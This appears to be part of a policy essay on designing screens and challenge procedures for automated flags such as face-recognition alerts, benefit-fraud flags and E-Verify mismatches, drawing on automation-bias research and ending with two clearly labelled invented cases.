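A screen could also list what the system did not check. HMRC's screen might have read, "Flights only. No ferry, train or payroll records." Staff could use a warning like this to decide where to look next, but they may not read it. After Stewart and Kukucka's tasks, 128 of 149 people made at least two mistakes in a six-item test about the candidates' details. In the second task, 26% of those who chose someone picked a man whose entry listed him as in prison at the time of the crime.

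Officials can overlook a fact that completely clears someone when it appears as one line of text beside a face. Requiring them to enter the missing fact, such as the result of a payroll search, might work better than a warning, but this is untested. Staff could learn to type anything that closes the box.

### When should the system show nothing?

Software can withhold a result when the evidence is weak. In *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, King (2023) proposed, but did not trial, stricter checks on the quality of a photograph before police search with it, especially for low-level crimes. These checks would stop some false leads before anyone saw a name, but they would also block some correct ones.

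An agency can also withhold results from the reviewer after the search. In slides from 2025, Patrick Grother, a face recognition specialist at NIST, compared reviewing up to eight candidates with reviewing only those above a threshold. In his example, the first candidate scored 3.142 and the second 2.998. With a threshold of 3.0, the reviewer sees only the first face and doesn't know that another scored almost as high.

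A screen that shows only the top candidate may leave out important information. *Next Generation Identification system*, a summary of FBI tests on fingerprint software, reports that the gap between the first and second scores was the best indicator that the first candidate was correct. A screen could show that the two scores were nearly tied without identifying the second candidate. Tests are still needed to show whether the gap is as informative for faces and whether seeing it would help officers.

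Kokje and colleagues suggest that systems could pass only uncertain cases to people, but people tend to have difficulty with the same faces as the systems. In Mueller and colleagues' study, people's ratings and the system's scores were moderately correlated for pairs of images of the same person. An uncertain face match should therefore go to someone who can use different evidence, such as a fingerprint.

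Officials also have to know what a blank screen means, since a benefit claim without a flag may still be fraudulent.

### Showing a set or a range

A *prediction set* lists several possible answers instead of one, and a longer list indicates more uncertainty. One method, conformal prediction, sets the list's length from past results. Suppose an agency knows which person in its database was the right match in each of 1,000 old searches. It finds the score that 900 of those matches reached, then lists everyone who reaches that score in a new search. If new searches resemble the old ones, the list will include the right person about 90% of the time.

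The 90% guarantee is an average over many searches, so the chance that a particular list includes the right person may be higher or lower. The guarantee also fails if the person is not in the database, because every name on the list is then wrong. A police system would need to include "none of these" as a possible answer.

Trials of conformal prediction sets have produced mixed results. Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets equally likely to contain the right answer. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that the sets helped with images unlike those the system had learned from. On easy images, they were no better than ordinary predictions and sometimes worse. A wrong item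 on the list harmed nobody in these experiments, but each extra name in a police search is someone detectives might investigate.

Ranges seem better suited to a predicted length of stay. Instead of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, nH Predict could have displayed "Half of similar patients left between day 11 and day 29" (invented figures). A reviewer would find it harder to treat day 17 as a deadline. The range would still depend on the quality of the past cases behind it, as the single figure does.

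### Can an assistant express doubt in words?

Officials who use a chatbot to summarise a file may get a sentence such as "this claimant probably has undeclared income" instead of a score. The wording can affect how much they rely on the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When an answer included a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with the system less often and were more accurate overall, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

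Expressions of doubt help only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers and trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Changing the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. Newer models may be better calibrated, but an agency can check its own assistant by collecting every answer that contains "probably" and counting how many were right. It could then display that count beside the word.

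### Redesigning a "100% match" alert

Suppose a casino's screen shows "100% MATCH", a banned man's name and two photographs side by side, much as in Reno. The replacement first shows the guard only the camera's picture, which is enough to find the person. After the guard records a few facts, it shows the banned man's photograph and details. The site's figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | New line | Reason and evidence |
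|---|---|---|
| First | "Possible resemblance. Identity not established." | A similarity score is not a probability, and labels encouraged overconfidence on doubtful pairs. This wording is untested. |
| First | No percentage or name | Random scores changed how alike faces looked, and adding scores to labels did not help people reject wrong answers. Hiding them from guards is untested. |
| First | "Enter the person's height and eye colour as you see them." | Delaying a system's answer reduced reliance on wrong answers, but also on correct ones. Asking for physical facts first is untested. |
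| Second | The banned man's photograph, height, eye colour and date of birth | These facts could have exposed the mistake in Reno. The evidence is one case, not a trial. |
| Second | "140 alerts here this year: 61 correct, 22 wrong, 57 never checked." | People reason better with counts. Their effect on overrides is untested. |
| Second | "Photograph added in March. Entry not reviewed since." | Old records have caused wrongful arrests. Displaying their age is untested. |
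| Second | "Same person", "different person" or "cannot tell" | Most people picked someone even when every candidate was innocent. The effect of adding "cannot tell" is untested. |

In the invented figures, 73% of the checked alerts were correct. The share of all alerts that were correct would be 44% if every unchecked alert was wrong and 84% if every unchecked alert was correct. A guard can see from the counts that a licence in another name deserves attention without knowing the exact probability.

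The new screen leaves out the listed man's past offences because background information influenced whom people picked. Omitting them is reasonable for someone banned for sleeping in a casino. But if the listed person is known to carry a gun, the guard needs a warning immediately, even though it may make an innocent lookalike seem more suspicious.

The two stages also take time, and guards may override more correct alerts. The casino should compare the two screens by measuring the share of wrong alerts that guards catch and the share of correct alerts they override. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, it would need about 390 wrong alerts on each screen. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rate of ten false alerts a year, collecting enough for both screens would take almost 80 years, so a practical test would have to use planted alerts.

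## What procedure lets an official, or the person flagged, challenge the result?

A full procedure for challenging a flag would begin with a step like the one on the redesigned casino screen, where a guard notes a stranger's height before seeing the banned man's details. It would end with the agency correcting its records. Researchers have mostly studied such steps separately, so how well they would work together is uncertain.

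### Judging the case before seeing the flag

Officials who record their own judgement before seeing the system's flag cannot have copied it from the system. Some forensic examiners use a similar method called *linear sequential unmasking*, recording what the evidence shows before they see anything that might influence them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends an expanded version for experts who assess people's mental health for the courts, because awareness of a bias is not enough to remove it.

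In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people who tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others used designs meant to make them think first, for example ones where they had to answer before seeing the suggestion or wait for it to appear.

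| Correct answers | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Thinking first reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but it did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, similarly found that when people judged whether defendants were guilty, wrong advice reduced their accuracy more if they saw it before giving their own judgement.

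Results with trained staff are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the system's flags accepted 65% of them, compared with 71% among the others. They were no more accurate, though they took no longer. After seeing the system's answers, they changed only 70 of their own 10,560, although the system was more accurate than they were.

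*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did worse when they judged a case before seeing the system's answer. In it, 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with a system that became less and less reliable. In the last block, where all the system's answers were wrong, people who judged each sound first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The people who judged first had often given the correct answer and then changed it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three ways of making them think first all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

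It therefore makes sense to require a first judgement mainly where it takes little time or effort and the official has evidence the system lacks. A benefits clerk can read the file before opening the flag. An officer responding to a camera alert can't assess the person before seeing the alert, because the alert is the reason for approaching them, but can record what the person looks like before seeing the watchlist entry.

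An official's first judgement, made before seeing the system's result, is also worth recording. Prison officials in Catalonia see a reoffending risk rating from a program called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, but nobody can tell from this how often they would have reached the same rating alone.

### Choosing the third check in advance

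When a flag contradicts a document, the official needs evidence that does not share a source of error with either one. Jager in Reno and O'Connell in Florida each made an extra check that could not have exposed the mistake. An agency can avoid such checks by deciding beforehand which check staff must make for each kind of conflict.

| Conflict | Third check | Added intrusion | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
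| A face match and a valid licence in another name | Compare the person's fingerprints with the listed person's | The police collect more biometric data | The police have no prints for the listed person |
| A wage record and payslips that disagree | Look for the wages in bank statements | The clerk sees unrelated spending | The employer paid in cash or into another account |
| A missing exit and a home-country entry stamp | Ask the airline whether the traveller boarded | The border agency learns more about the trip | The traveller left by road |
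| A predicted discharge date and nursing notes that disagree | Ask a clinician who has not seen the date to examine the patient | A sick patient has another examination | Clinicians disagree about the care needed |

These checks are a small burden compared with a wrongful arrest, but part of that burden falls on innocent people. Police can limit the intrusion of a fingerprint check by comparing the prints only with the listed person's and then deleting them. Searching every stored print would let police use a false alert to look for other reasons to hold someone. Refusing to give prints shouldn't count as evidence that the flag is right, since innocent people may also object.

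The rule should also specify what doesn't count as a check. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites a draft standard that would stop police from corroborating a face match with an eyewitness identification alone.

### Avoiding harm that is hard to undo

Until the check is finished, the official should choose the action that would do the least harm if it proved wrong. For a benefit claim, this usually means continuing to pay. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people could lose the means to live while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits, reasoning that those benefits did not depend on financial need and that the decisions relied mostly on medical records.

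In HMRC's first national check on child benefit, paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million if every family had two children. HMRC could have tried to recover that money, and it put its total savings at about £60 million. On the same assumption, suspending payments withheld about £2.8 million a month from the 14,400 eligible families. HMRC later paid them back, but a late payment doesn't undo missed rent or a loan taken out to buy food.

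Street stops are harder because letting a wanted person leave may also be irreversible. A short stop without handcuffs is a reasonable compromise if nothing suggests that the person is dangerous. If the listed person is wanted for a shooting, an officer may first need to search the person stopped. Every stop needs a time limit because a broken fingerprint reader could extend it from five minutes to an hour.

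### Requiring a reason for following the flag too

Officials may follow a flag even when they know they would decide better by checking the case themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains this with a simple model. Suppose a clerk would be right 90% of the time after checking a case and 80% of the time by accepting the system's answer. A clerk who thinks the extra ten percentage points aren't worth the effort will accept the answer, even without overestimating the system.

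If only overrides need a written explanation, the paperwork adds to the work of checking. An agency could instead require officials to give a reason whenever a flag contradicts a document, whether they follow the flag or override it. At five minutes each, three such conflicts a day would take a clerk 15 minutes. The form should include a field for evidence that the document is wrong. In Reno, Jager would have had to write that he had a feeling about a friend at the licensing office, and his supervisor might have noticed that this was weak evidence.

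Officials may get around the rule by giving stock reasons such as "document not credible", so someone has to read a sample of them. *When Thinking Pays Off* instead proposes a bonus for decisions people make independently. A public agency might prefer to allow more time for difficult cases, since a cash bonus could encourage clerks to spend hours on flags that are plainly correct.

### Keeping the first answer from the second reviewer

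In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Other FBI examiners confirmed the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it. Spanish police identified the print as another man's. Fitzgerald's checklist for face recognition cases includes checking whether the reviewers knew each other's decisions.

A suggestion can influence even very experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced group rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. A second reviewer might be influenced in a similar way by the first reviewer's answer.

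Suppose one reviewer wrongly accepts half of the lookalikes that a face search finds. If a second reviewer knows the first reviewer's answer and agrees with it 90% of the time, both will accept 45% of the lookalikes. If the second reviewer doesn't know that answer and also wrongly accepts half, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 25%. The true figure would probably be higher than 25%, because the reviewers see the same two pictures.

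Requiring two people to agree also loses correct matches. If each recognises 95% of true pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, both would accept only about 90%. A disagreement should therefore lead to the third check instead of an automatic release.

The second reviewer also needs to be good at comparing faces. Fitzgerald cites research by Heyer and colleagues in which professional reviewers who compared up to ten faces a day were wrong 24% of the time, while novices were wrong 19% of the time. Professionals who compared more than 50 a day were wrong 10% of the time. Practice may explain the lower rate, but people who are good at comparing faces may also be more likely to stay in those jobs.

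### Telling the person which record caused the flag

European and British data protection law generally gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but that right is hard to use without knowing which record is wrong. The notice should name the record, its date and the detail that does not match, and say what evidence would settle the matter and whom to contact. Police may have to withhold these details during an investigation, but after a mistaken street stop they can usually give them to the person stopped.

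One example of such a challenge comes from E-Verify, a US government service that employers use to check whether new employees may work in the country. The employer enters details such as the employee's name, birth date and Social Security number, and the service compares them with federal records. If it cannot confirm that the person may work, it issues a *tentative nonconfirmation*, also called a mismatch.

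According to E-Verify's *Tentative Nonconfirmations (Mismatches)*, the employer must tell the employee about the mismatch in private, check the details for mistakes and provide a notice naming the agency whose records do not match. The employee has ten federal working days from the mismatch to decide whether to contest it. An employee who contests it then has eight federal working days to start resolving it with the agencies named in the notice. The employer may not dismiss or suspend the employee, or reduce their pay, because of the mismatch unless it becomes final or the employee chooses not to contest it.

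Rosemary Jenks, who campaigns for all employers to use E-Verify, told Congress that the service ran about 43.5 million checks in the year to September 2024, of which roughly 729,000 produced a mismatch (Jenks, 2025, *E-Verify*).

| Outcome | Cases | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed after a mismatch | 72,121 | 10% |
| Contested and refused | 7,323 | 1% |
| Not contested | 234,660 | 32% |
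| Unresolved or still in progress | 414,966 | 57% |

Assuming everyone in the first row contested the mismatch, about 91% of the decided challenges succeeded. But those challenges account for only 11% of all mismatches and, as with insurance appeals, we can't infer from their success rate how many of the other flags were wrong. The unresolved cases include some that employers closed because the employee had left.

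Jenks believes that people who don't contest a mismatch are generally not authorised to work. That is plausible for many of them, since they would have little to gain from contacting a government agency. But the National Immigration Forum says many workers do not understand the process or do not know they can contest a mismatch. Hahn (2025), in *E-Verify*, adds that some employers never tell their workers about the mismatch, and that workers can lose time and wages visiting government offices. Jessie Hahn works for the National Immigration Law Center, which opposes expanding the service.

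In a 2013 survey published by E-Verify, 93% of employers that had received mismatches said they always told workers about them in private, and 84% said they always did so in writing. About 3% agreed that they discouraged workers from challenging mismatches. Employers who break the rules may not admit it, so these figures are probably too favourable. Language can also be an obstacle because the notice prints in English unless the employer chooses Spanish.

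Westat, the research company that ran the survey, estimated in 2012 that 6% of final nonconfirmations went to people who were allowed to work. If that rate still applied, about 14,500 of the people who lost or did not contest their cases in 2024 were allowed to work. The estimate is old and, according to Hahn, Westat assumed that 70% of workers had received proper notice. The government could get a better figure by investigating a random sample of uncontested mismatches.

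Workers can follow every step and still fail the check. E-Verify's *Alert* says that, because of a technical error, some people whose cases began between 9 April and 5 May 2025 may have received a final nonconfirmation even though they had visited a Social Security office as instructed. Their employers had to open new cases. Hahn says workers have no formal appeal against a final result, and another employer may run into the same faulty record. The law also protects employers who rely on the result in good faith, so a wrongly dismissed worker may have nobody to sue.

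Some problems are easy to fix. About a quarter of employers in the 2013 survey had caused a mismatch by entering something incorrectly, and E-Verify now prompts employers to check their typing first. After the service was unavailable in October 2025, it gave workers extra time to contest mismatches. Sending notices directly to workers would also make them less dependent on their employers. These procedures could soon affect more people, because in November 2026 the government flagged 1,579 federal contractors over possible gaps in their use of E-Verify (Betz and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*).

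### Reporting outcomes and planting test flags

Officials may not notice when a system starts to fail. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, only six of 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, although its accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero. An agency therefore needs to count confirmed mistakes and report them to its staff and the developer. It should also investigate some flags that nobody challenged.

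Planted flags are a quicker way to measure the catch rate. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a proposal for "reliance drills" to monitor people's dependence on AI.

A benefits office could create files for invented claimants and attach known false flags to some and correct flags to others, so that staff couldn't pass the test by overriding every flag. If staff caught 30 of 50 false flags, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Staff may recognise the invented files, or resent the test if managers use it to punish individuals.

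As in the study of West Point cadets, recording people's first judgements would also help distinguish those who give in to wrong advice from those who resist correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same distinction. The first group may need more confidence in their evidence, while the second may need to take the system more seriously.

### The case against easy overrides

A clerk who can easily override a flag might do so for a friend, for a bribe, or because they believe people from one ethnic group more readily than another. A written reason helps only if it is honest, so the licensing office or bank should send the result of the third check directly to the case file. That way, a clerk can't invent a phone call. Managers should review samples of both overrides and followed flags, since a biased clerk may also follow flags selectively.

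Another objection is that fraudsters would exploit the rule. E-Verify already misses many people who use someone else's identity. An older Westat evaluation, quoted in American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify*, estimated that 3.3% of all cases involved unauthorised workers whom E-Verify cleared, and 0.7% involved authorised workers whom it flagged. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2021) found that E-Verify had cleared about 280,000 non-citizens in 2019 without checking their photographs. If staff had to accept every genuine document, impostors would get through even more easily. Under the procedure here, a document leads to another check but does not cancel the flag.

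Accuracy is also a concern. Carragher and colleagues found that the average person using a good face-matching system does worse than the system alone. This is a strong argument against letting officials override a match because two faces look different to them, but a weaker one when an official has a fingerprint result that the system never used.

The extra checks also take time. Suppose an airport handles 20,000 passengers a day and flags 1% of them, and documents contradict a tenth of those flags. At 15 minutes each, the 20 checks would take five hours of staff time. If most of those passengers arrived on three morning flights, the queue could grow quickly. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* suggests that hurried officials would rely more on the system, so the airport needs a separate desk for these checks.

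Some overrides deserve more caution than others. A Spanish police officer who raises a woman's VioGén risk rating may use up protection that someone else needs, but an officer who wrongly lowers it may leave her in danger. Police could reasonably require a second person's agreement only when an officer wants to lower the rating.

### A street stop

This case and the next are invented. A camera outside a station flags a man as Daniel Reed, who is wanted for burglary. The officer's phone first shows only the camera's picture. She finds the man, records that he is about 1.75 metres tall with brown eyes, and then opens the watchlist entry. Reed is 1.78 metres tall and also has brown eyes, so she can't tell from the description whether the man is Reed.

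The man shows a licence in the name of Thomas Hale, and the licensing office confirms it is valid. Under the force's rule for this conflict, officers compare the man's fingerprints with those in Reed's custody record. The officer explains why she stopped him, does not handcuff him and says the check should take about five minutes. Meanwhile, a colleague who doesn't know her opinion compares the photographs and answers "cannot tell".

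The fingerprints do not match, so the officer lets Hale go and records the reason. She gives him a note that identifies the photograph that triggered the alert and explains how to complain. The force deletes his fingerprints, counts the alert as false and reports the error to the developer. If the prints had matched, she would have arrested him as Reed and kept the licence as possible evidence of identity fraud. If the fingerprint reader had failed, she would have had to use the remaining evidence, such as his date of birth, to decide within the time limit, and write down why.

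### A benefits claim

Anna Lewis claims £100 a week after losing her job at a warehouse in January. A clerk reads her payslips and records that she appears to be entitled. He then opens a flag showing that the warehouse paid her £1,200 in March. The warehouse supplied both the payslips and the wage record, so asking its payroll office to read out the entry would not be an independent check. The clerk's office requires him to ask for a bank statement for March.

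The clerk keeps paying Lewis and sends her a notice with the employer's name, the month and the amount. She replies that another woman called Lewis started at the warehouse in March. Her bank statement shows no wages, and a second clerk, who has not seen the first clerk's conclusion, agrees that she is entitled. The first clerk overrides the flag and gives the bank statement as his reason. He also asks the warehouse to correct its record, because the same flag could otherwise return in April.

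If the statement had shown the £1,200, the clerk would have followed the flag. Two weeks of checking would have cost the office at most £200, which it could try to recover from later payments. His first judgement would stay on file as an error that the system had corrected.
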